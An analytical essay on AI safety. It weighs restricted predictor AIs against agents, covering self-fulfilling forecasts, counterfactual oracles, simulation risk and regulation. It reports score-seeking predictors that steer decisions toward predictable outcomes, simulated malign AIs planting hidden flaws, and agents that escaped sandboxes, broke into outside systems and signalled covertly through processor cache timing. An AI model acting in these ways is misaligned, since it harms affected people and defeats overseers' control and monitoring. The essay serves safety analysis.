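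The danger of harmful plans is a reason to add safeguards to a restricted system when people can test the work in stages or divide it into narrow questions. It becomes a reason not to rely on such a system at all when an act needs a new plan and cannot be tried first. But an agent's plan for the same act would be just as hard to check, and the agent might carry it out without asking. Premise 6 therefore limits what agency restriction can safely achieve, but a restricted system keeps its advantage over an agent.

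### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that returns only probabilities can't write a dangerous script, but its forecasts can still change what happens. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw and the chance is 98%. The AI could truthfully announce either 5% or 98%, because each becomes correct once the newspaper prints it. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* calls such a forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy or a fixed point.

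The two forecasts are equally honest, but they don't score equally well. Their average logarithmic losses, where lower is better, are

5%: −(0.05 ln 0.05 + 0.95 ln 0.95) ≈ 0.20

98%: −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.10.

A bank run is easier to predict than continued calm. If a process selects forecasts by the prediction loss they actually incur, it will favour announcing a run, and the announcement will ruin a bank that would probably have survived without it.

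*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smoother version of the bank run, with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected loss, so scoring forecasts for accuracy does not favor the bank's survival over its collapse.

They also prove that a forecaster may score best by reporting something other than its true belief. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster that reports its true belief, provided that the report doesn't affect the event. When the report does affect the event, every such rule fails to do this in some cases, even where exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. In a toy simulation, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that bring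 the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to a self-consistent one, as long as the forecaster's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for them is self-consistent, since a forecast of 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 20% doesn't trigger it, so the risk stays at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the care, so it also leads to the most deaths. Its average log loss is about 0.44, while any higher forecast would have a loss above 1.03.

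These results assume that the forecaster picks its answer for the score it expects, which is consequentialist cognition with the score as its target. Training on a fixed set of past records doesn't reward this. Hudson lists four ways in which it could happen anyway:

- The model runs a search, by design or because it learned to, and picks the forecast with the best expected score.
- Something other than ordinary training, such as economic competition, selects among models.
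- The model learns from historical data and generalizes badly to a setting where its forecasts matter.
- Developers build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment of their parameters.

Consequence invariance forbids selecting models for the effects of their forecasts. If a model trained purely on prediction learned a search that chose forecasts for their effects on the world, that would be spontaneous emergence. So the fear that a predictor would push the world towards predictable outcomes depends on the critics' other premises.

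If predicting a bank's failure can cause it, a high and a low probability can both turn out correct, whether or not the forecaster has goals. A forecaster with no preference about the outcome still has to give one number, and if it gives 98% because of some accident in its parameters, the bank fails.

### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

One remedy is to ask about a world in which the forecast has no influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke call their version a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the event and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the system shuts down the oracle with no reward before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

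R = I · S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is what actually happens, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 otherwise. Only hidden answers earn anything, so the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains, the oracle then has no incentive to influence the actual world, because the actual world doesn't affect its reward.

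This works well for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. The oracle might give a 60% chance of a bank run if nobody reads the forecast. The central bank could then lend the bank money and prevent the run, which would make the forecast look wrong even though it had served its purpose.

In other cases, an answer can become badly wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. A public prediction of 10.5 would have been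 correct for that company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

The method also needs questions that an automatic process can check. If someone asks whether a treatment works, people must test it in the cases where the oracle's answer stays hidden. They must also not ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, because the first oracle's forecast would then reflect the second one's influence.

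Heitzig (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Anyone who asks a question expects to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody reads it describes the wrong world. For example, a founder whose investors will see the answer wants to know how likely her company is to succeed once they have seen it. The bank's warning is an exception, because the central bank wanted to know what would happen without its help.

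### Choosing between two correct forecasts

Fornasiere and colleagues avoid Heitzig's objection by putting the announcement into the question. They would ask the Scientist AI how likely an event would be if the AI gave a particular probability. In the bank example, it would assign a run a 5% chance if the newspaper prints 5%, and a 98% chance if the newspaper prints 98%. An editor who sees both results can choose to print 5%.

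People can thus openly choose which future to bring about, or write rules for choosing, instead of leaving the choice to the predictor. Bengio and colleagues give the choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. If no forecast is self-consistent, they suggest picking one that comes close. In Hudson's hospital example, however, the forecast closest to its own result is 70%, which is off by 20 percentage points and leads to no extra care, so the scaffold would have to put patients' lives ahead of consistency.

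This approach needs good estimates of what would follow announcements that nobody makes, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that making such estimates accurately is an open problem. One difficulty is that we can observe only what follows the forecast somebody published. If newspapers have only ever printed low forecasts for sound banks, the records contain little evidence about what a high one would do.

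Heitzig prefers to remove the choice by reporting a range of probabilities. Suppose forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true for the founder's company. The oracle reports a set C that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the chance of success if readers act on C′, a part of the range. However readers narrow the range, the resulting chance stays inside it, and the range includes no value that some reading wouldn't bring about. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so a fixed rule can determine the answer.

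When the oracle may report only intervals, and readers react in a reasonably steady way, its answer runs from the chance of success with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. Suppose the company has a 40% chance of success if the founder hears no forecast. Announcing 40% discourages her investors and lowers the chance to 31%, announcing 31% lowers it to 27%, and so on down to 10%. The oracle therefore reports a range from 10% to 40%.

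This range leaves out 80% and 90%, although either would be correct if the oracle announced it. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every self-consistent forecast, here from 10% to 90%, and leaves open which version is better, so designers would have to choose. A range also influences people. If the newspaper reported that the chance of a bank run was between 5% and 98%, many depositors would withdraw their money. Heitzig accepts this influence because people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

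Asking what each available action would lead to is often simpler. The hospital could ask for the death rate with and without extra care, get 20% and 90%, and provide the care. A disinterested predictor would answer honestly. But Hudson shows that a predictor seeking a high score would do better by claiming that the death rate with care would be above 90%, because the hospital would then withhold the care, and a 90% death rate is easier to predict than a 20% one.

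Hudson proposes having at least two predictors compete, and subtracting the average score of the others from each predictor's score. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome, because the others' scores rise too. Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the preferred action in every equilibrium. In a toy environment, this training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

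Self-fulfilling forecasts are a reason to add safeguards beyond restricting a system's agency. Any forecaster with a large audience, including a human economist, has this problem. An agent would have it too, and might also have goals that favor one forecast coming true.

### Predicting people who have goals

A predictor of text can also do harm because the writer it predicts has goals. An accurate predictor given the opening of a fraudster's email to a pensioner continues the fraud. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a language model often behaves like an agent, especially when its context sets a goal, because it imitates humans, who are agents. The paperclip script is a mild example, since the model wrote what a capable assistant would have written.

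This danger is more worrying than the one in Veedrac's story, where nobody was trying to make the user run the program. Here the fraudster wants the pensioner to send money, and an accurate continuation will include the flattery and false urgency that serve this purpose. The predictor does not have the goal of getting the money, but its text can be just as manipulative as if it did.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, discusses such risks in using a powerful predictor to write plans for preventing an AI catastrophe. Among other risks, the model might secretly be a deceptive agent, or it might correctly predict what humans would write and its outputs could still be unsafe. Separately, the model might predict what a malign AI would write, which the paper calls simulation risk. The paper warns that this risk grows with the ambition of the request, because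 to get more out of the model, people have to describe a less likely situation, and the model then has to predict what else would be true in it.

Suppose a user gives a predictor the title page of a working design for self-replicating machines and asks for the rest. The predictor has to estimate who might have written it. To use invented numbers, suppose it starts with a 99.9% chance of a human team and a 0.1% chance of a hostile superhuman AI. A human team would manage a working design one time in 10,000, and the AI one time in ten. Given that the design works, the two authors are about equally likely. So about half the time, an accurate predictor would write what a hostile AI would write, perhaps including a hidden flaw that serves the AI's purposes. If the user had asked for a soup recipe, which both authors could write equally well, the chance of a hostile author would have stayed at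 0.1%.

As in the calculation for harmful plans, demanding a rare success favours whatever is unusually good at achieving it. Hubinger and co-authors still thought that asking a predictor for text from a world where things went well could be much better than just hoping for such a world. This holds mainly when the predictor assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing.

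Later work tries to stop the predictor from writing as if it were someone else. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose can estimate the probability that a fraudster would write a given sentence, but it returns only that probability and doesn't write a fraudulent email. LawZero also plans to ban public questions about how agents behave, which would keep users from rebuilding the email word by word.

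These measures control access to the ability without removing it. A guardrail that detects fraudulent emails needs information about how fraudsters write, and an operator with full access could use the guardrail for more than detection. LawZero's safety guarantee doesn't cover such misuse.

An imitated agent is also more limited than an agent with its own goal. The fraudster's purpose lasts only as long as the text requires it, unless imitation creates a stable preference, and there is no good evidence that it does. The email has no effect until somebody reads it, and code has no effect until somebody runs it. For everyday requests, appropriate safeguards against the dangers of imitation include asking for probabilities instead of continuations and checking generated code before running it.

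The risk of imitating an agent is a stronger objection to using a text predictor for a pivotal act. The requested text would go far beyond anything people have written, so its most likely author may be something more capable than a person, and readers may be unable to find what is wrong with it. That is a good reason not to rely on imitation for such an act, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a system that only assigns probabilities to statements people give it.

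## What changes if optimization has to be added on purpose

If researchers tested predictors of every available size for standing preferences and found none, premise 5 of the critics' case would lose its support. Predictors would then seem to acquire goals only when somebody adds them. But the effect on the rest of the case would depend on why the predictors had no goals.

### Two explanations for a negative result

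Predictors might become highly capable and still have no preference about the world. One might, for example, help a team find cancer treatments, repair rocket engines and improve methods for aligning AI by answering one question at a time. Such a predictor would also weaken premise 2, because a system without goals would be doing much of the work that critics think requires goals. The team would still have to compare plans by their outcomes.

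Alternatively, predictors might lack goals because they are still bad at long tasks. Soares would expect this, since he thinks being able to do long tasks is almost the same thing as wanting things. The inability that made a predictor safe would also make it useless, so premise 2 would still stand. Researchers could also conclude little about stronger predictors, which might acquire goals once they could do long tasks.

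A test for preferences can't distinguish these explanations, because it comes out negative either way. Researchers would have to measure how well the same predictors do on long tasks, and there is little evidence about that. Base models can solve many short problems with checkable answers, but developers usually train them further before giving them long projects.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could solve hard, open-ended problems, but whose persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. Ability and persistence appeared together, as Soares would predict. However, OpenAI had trained the model for long-running tasks, so the case doesn't show whether a pure predictor could support a long project while a person kept track of the goal.

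### Four ways for a restricted project to fail

A simple model shows how much could depend on emergence. A group builds a restricted AI to do work that would prevent a catastrophe, and the project can fail in four ways:

- The AI becomes an optimizer by itself (probability e).
- The AI is too weak or too slow for the work (u).
- The AI has no goal but still produces a plan or forecast that leads to disaster (p).
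- Other people add agency, to this AI or another, and the resulting agent causes the catastrophe (c).

If these are independent, the chance of success is

(1 − e)(1 − u)(1 − p)(1 − c).

The table uses invented numbers for a pessimist and an optimist about the last three.

| View | u | p | c | Success if e = 0.6 | Success if e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
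| Optimist | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

Ruling out emergence makes success two and a half times as likely in both rows, but the optimist gains about 35 percentage points and the pessimist only 12. A critic who expects the project to fail for other reasons can therefore give up premise 5 completely and still think the project will probably fail. Once e is zero, the pessimist would gain most from a more useful AI or from stopping other people's agents. Reducing either u or c to zero would double the chance of success to 0.40, while reducing p to zero would raise it only to 0.25.

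The two explanations show that it is wrong to assume e and u are independent. Suppose the pessimist learns that predictors don't become optimizers. If the reason is that predictors are weak at long tasks, u might rise to 0.8. The chance of success would then be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.08, the same as before the pessimist learned this. If the reason is that predictors are highly capable without goals, u might fall to 0.2 and the chance of success would rise to 0.32.

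A useful predictor may also change c. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models which only serve as tools will be an "accelerant" once agents arrive, because the agents can use the models' planning ability. If this raised c from 0.5 to 0.6 in the favourable case, success would fall from 0.32 to about 0.26. A useful predictor could instead lower c, since people who get what they need from it have less reason to build an agent.

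### Why people would add agency

Gwern gives the fullest argument for a high c in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His argument is partly economic. He argues that people want to arrive without driving more than they want good advice about a route. A person who must approve every step also limits how fast a system can work. If human review takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a high-speed trading system can never run more than twice as fast if a human trader causes half of its delay.

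The human may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, Gwern writes, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

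He also cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that it trained by reinforcement learning. The optimizer was a separate system that the company trained for a different objective, not something the predictor turned into.

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a compound becomes toxic to cells at some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. A learner that receives results for random doses needs roughly 1,000 results to find the threshold to within a milligram. A learner that always tests the dose halfway between the highest known safe dose and the lowest known toxic one needs about ten. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

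He adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so can do anything a tool can do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. Even then, it doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is. It also compares only performance, whereas people restrict agency because of what an agent might do with its abilities.

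The argument about intelligence is weaker than the economic one because many of the "actions" Gwern describes affect only the system's own computation or training, such as selecting which part of an image to examine or how much to adjust a parameter. Designers can allow these without giving a system goals about the world. They can also let a component propose experiments, as LawZero does, while people decide whether to run them. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, although he thinks it is the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Prediction could therefore supply most of a system's knowledge, and developers could decide separately whether to train it to act.

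Developers can also add agency without any training, by building a scaffold that gives a predictor memory, tools and a task loop. Like the program that linked the vaccine services, the scaffold could keep returning to a goal stored in a file, such as finding a treatment for a cancer, even though the predictor would only estimate probabilities.

A goal written in a file is less worrying in one respect than a goal that emerged inside the predictor, because anyone with access can read the file and change it. Outcome-based training removes that advantage. If developers reward a model for reaching targets in a loop built around such a file, the tendency to overcome obstacles becomes part of the model's parameters, where editing the file can't remove it.

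Companies now do both. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI, seeking a lead over its rivals, had released two new reasoning models together with Codex CLI, an open-source agent that helps programmers write code. By October 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, many of OpenAI's recent models were meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use apps on people's behalf.

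Gwern was therefore right that people would want agents and that companies would build them. This makes a high c more plausible but doesn't establish it, because c also requires that one of these agents cause a catastrophe. He grants that law or the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Whether this makes restriction unsafe

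A predictor doesn't become more dangerous because another company sells agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a comment in an online discussion of the question, points out that other approaches have the same problem, because if someone learns to build an aligned general AI, other people can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent. The author therefore thinks this danger is hardly an argument against research on tool AI.

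Critics can reply that an aligned agent could perform a pivotal act and stop everyone else, whereas a predictor could only give advice. But this reply relies on premise 2 again, because it assumes that people could not perform the act themselves with that advice. Without premise 2, the argument from competition shows that restrictions on agency would be hard to enforce, and it applies equally to any other safety measure that costs money or slows a product down.

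Still, the designers of a restricted system have some influence over how easily others can turn it into an agent. If they publish the predictor's parameters, anyone with enough computing power can put it in a loop or train it on outcomes. If they keep the parameters secret and sell only probabilities for factual statements, an outsider would have to build an agent out of slow and limited answers. The owner could still convert the predictor, and might decide to when a competitor's agent starts to win customers. The predictor's answers might even contribute to that decision, since *Tools want to become agents* suggests that the best plan for the owner's goals may be to run the tool as an agent.

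*LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests, more radically, that perhaps people should speed up research on agents and slow down work on tools that plan, so that agents arrive before there is much planning ability for them to use. It also considers restricting or banning agents while promoting language models as tools, but expects people to build agents anyway.

This proposal has some merit, because weak agents can reveal problems while people can still fix them. But it assumes that a ban would be useless if some people broke it. If a restricted AI needed five years to help solve the alignment problem, a law that delayed dangerous agents by six years would be enough. Speeding up agents would also bring the danger forward, with no guarantee that developers would learn quickly enough from early failures.

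### What a law could restrict

If optimization has to be added on purpose, a law can target the step where people add it. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would target long-term planning. They argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist control, including those that don't use reinforcement learning. They also think tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. They conclude that governments should forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, emphasizes the prospect of AI systems "that cannot be safely tested".

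The ban would complement the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio, one of Cohen's co-authors, because it would leave predictors legal while removing their most dangerous competitors. Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting, which could help a government discover a banned project before the developer finished it.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A developer could train a model only on tasks that last an hour, then use a scaffold to combine thousands of them into a year-long project. An inspector who examined only the model would not find the long-term planner. *Position* (2025) proposes to regulate AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which would count the model and the scaffold as one system. A regulator could apply this approach most directly to agents already running, so it would work better as a rule for deployment than for training.

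A law could instead target outcome-based training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, each developer would write a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks. Such a requirement would regulate the process described in premise 4 as a source of planners, but not ordinary prediction. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

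A rule about rewards would also have a gap. A developer could record the behaviour of an agent trained on outcomes, then train a predictor to imitate the recordings. The developer would have rewarded the predictor only for accurate prediction, but it might act much like the agent. Gwern regards imitation learning as a form of reinforcement learning for a similar reason. To close the gap, the rule would have to cover the source of the training data as well as the training method.

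The last option is to restrict access to tools. An operator can do this in minutes without retraining the model, but can reverse it just as quickly. Other people also need a way to check that a running agent has only the access it is supposed to have. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* discusses a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs before deployment, so that people can trace what each one does. IDs would help enforce limits on companies that register their agents, but would be less useful against an operator who wanted to hide an agent.

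### OpenAI's pause on tool use

OpenAI restricted tool access after several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a software flaw in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

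A second incident led to the September pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached the web and contacted another company's chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training, evaluating and otherwise running its most capable models with tools, and defined tool use broadly. The pause apparently would not have covered a model that only wrote text. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead connected the decision with agents that had probed government websites, and counted it as the company's second pause in three months.

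The pause lasted eleven days, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. In place of the pause, OpenAI adopted a narrower restriction that frontier models train without access to the live internet. They can still use browsers, code environments and other software, but only inside an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI says the models must still learn to search for information and work with web applications.

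The restriction therefore limits what the models can reach, which makes their step 5 narrower, like the text-only oracle's, but outcome-based training still strengthens the forecasting and choosing in steps 3 and 4. The pause also did not remove the commercial reason for training agents, since OpenAI built a copy of the web so that the models could keep learning to use the web.

OpenAI's tests also show how difficult it is to close every channel. After the July incident, the company kept some connections for logging, metrics and authentication. It then set its own agents to attack the system, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave them limited internet access. Engadget also reports that some agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and that agents found a way to pass messages to one another by manipulating a processor's cache and timing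 how long it took to load data. OpenAI says it has fixed these weaknesses and added checks for agents trying to collaborate.

This better supports premise 3, the claim that narrowing the output channel leaves the planning in place. None of it is evidence that optimization emerges by itself, because OpenAI was training its frontier models by reinforcement learning and giving them tools.

By December 2026, the pause on tool use had been over for two months, but the ban on live internet access had no announced end. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that frontier training still ran without live internet access. The company also described pausing internal training and holding back models as ways to pace its work when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

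Help Net Security reports that the safeguards brought "significant costs and delays" to OpenAI's frontier research and an estimated 20% increase in the computing needed for the model activity that the company monitors. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

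One developer's restraint may also do little to reduce c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers each have an independent 7% chance of building an agent that causes a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. If one developer gives up agents, the chance falls only to about 48%. If a shared standard halves every developer's risk, it falls to about 30%.

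A shared standard requires a way for developers to check on one another. In November, OpenAI gave four outside organizations access to internal material (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the evaluation, this can include source code, training data and saved versions of models. METR, one of the four, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Evaluators with this much access could probably tell whether a developer was rewarding a model for results or had reconnected it to the internet. But they can examine only the companies that let them in, and they can't stop a training run.

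At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. As a basis for setting them, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in combination with other evaluations. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

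exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives every correct token 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

A limit on predictive ability would be a natural precaution if better prediction eventually produced optimizers by itself. OpenAI gives another reason, closer to premise 6. It argues that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what they could understand. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models.

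But if optimization has to be added, perplexity measures the wrong thing. A predictor has the same perplexity whether it answers one question or runs inside a scaffold that pursues a goal for months. Outcome-based training can also make a model much better at reasoning without improving its perplexity. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. If regulators relied on perplexity alone, a developer could keep a model just within the limit and then add as much agency as it wanted.
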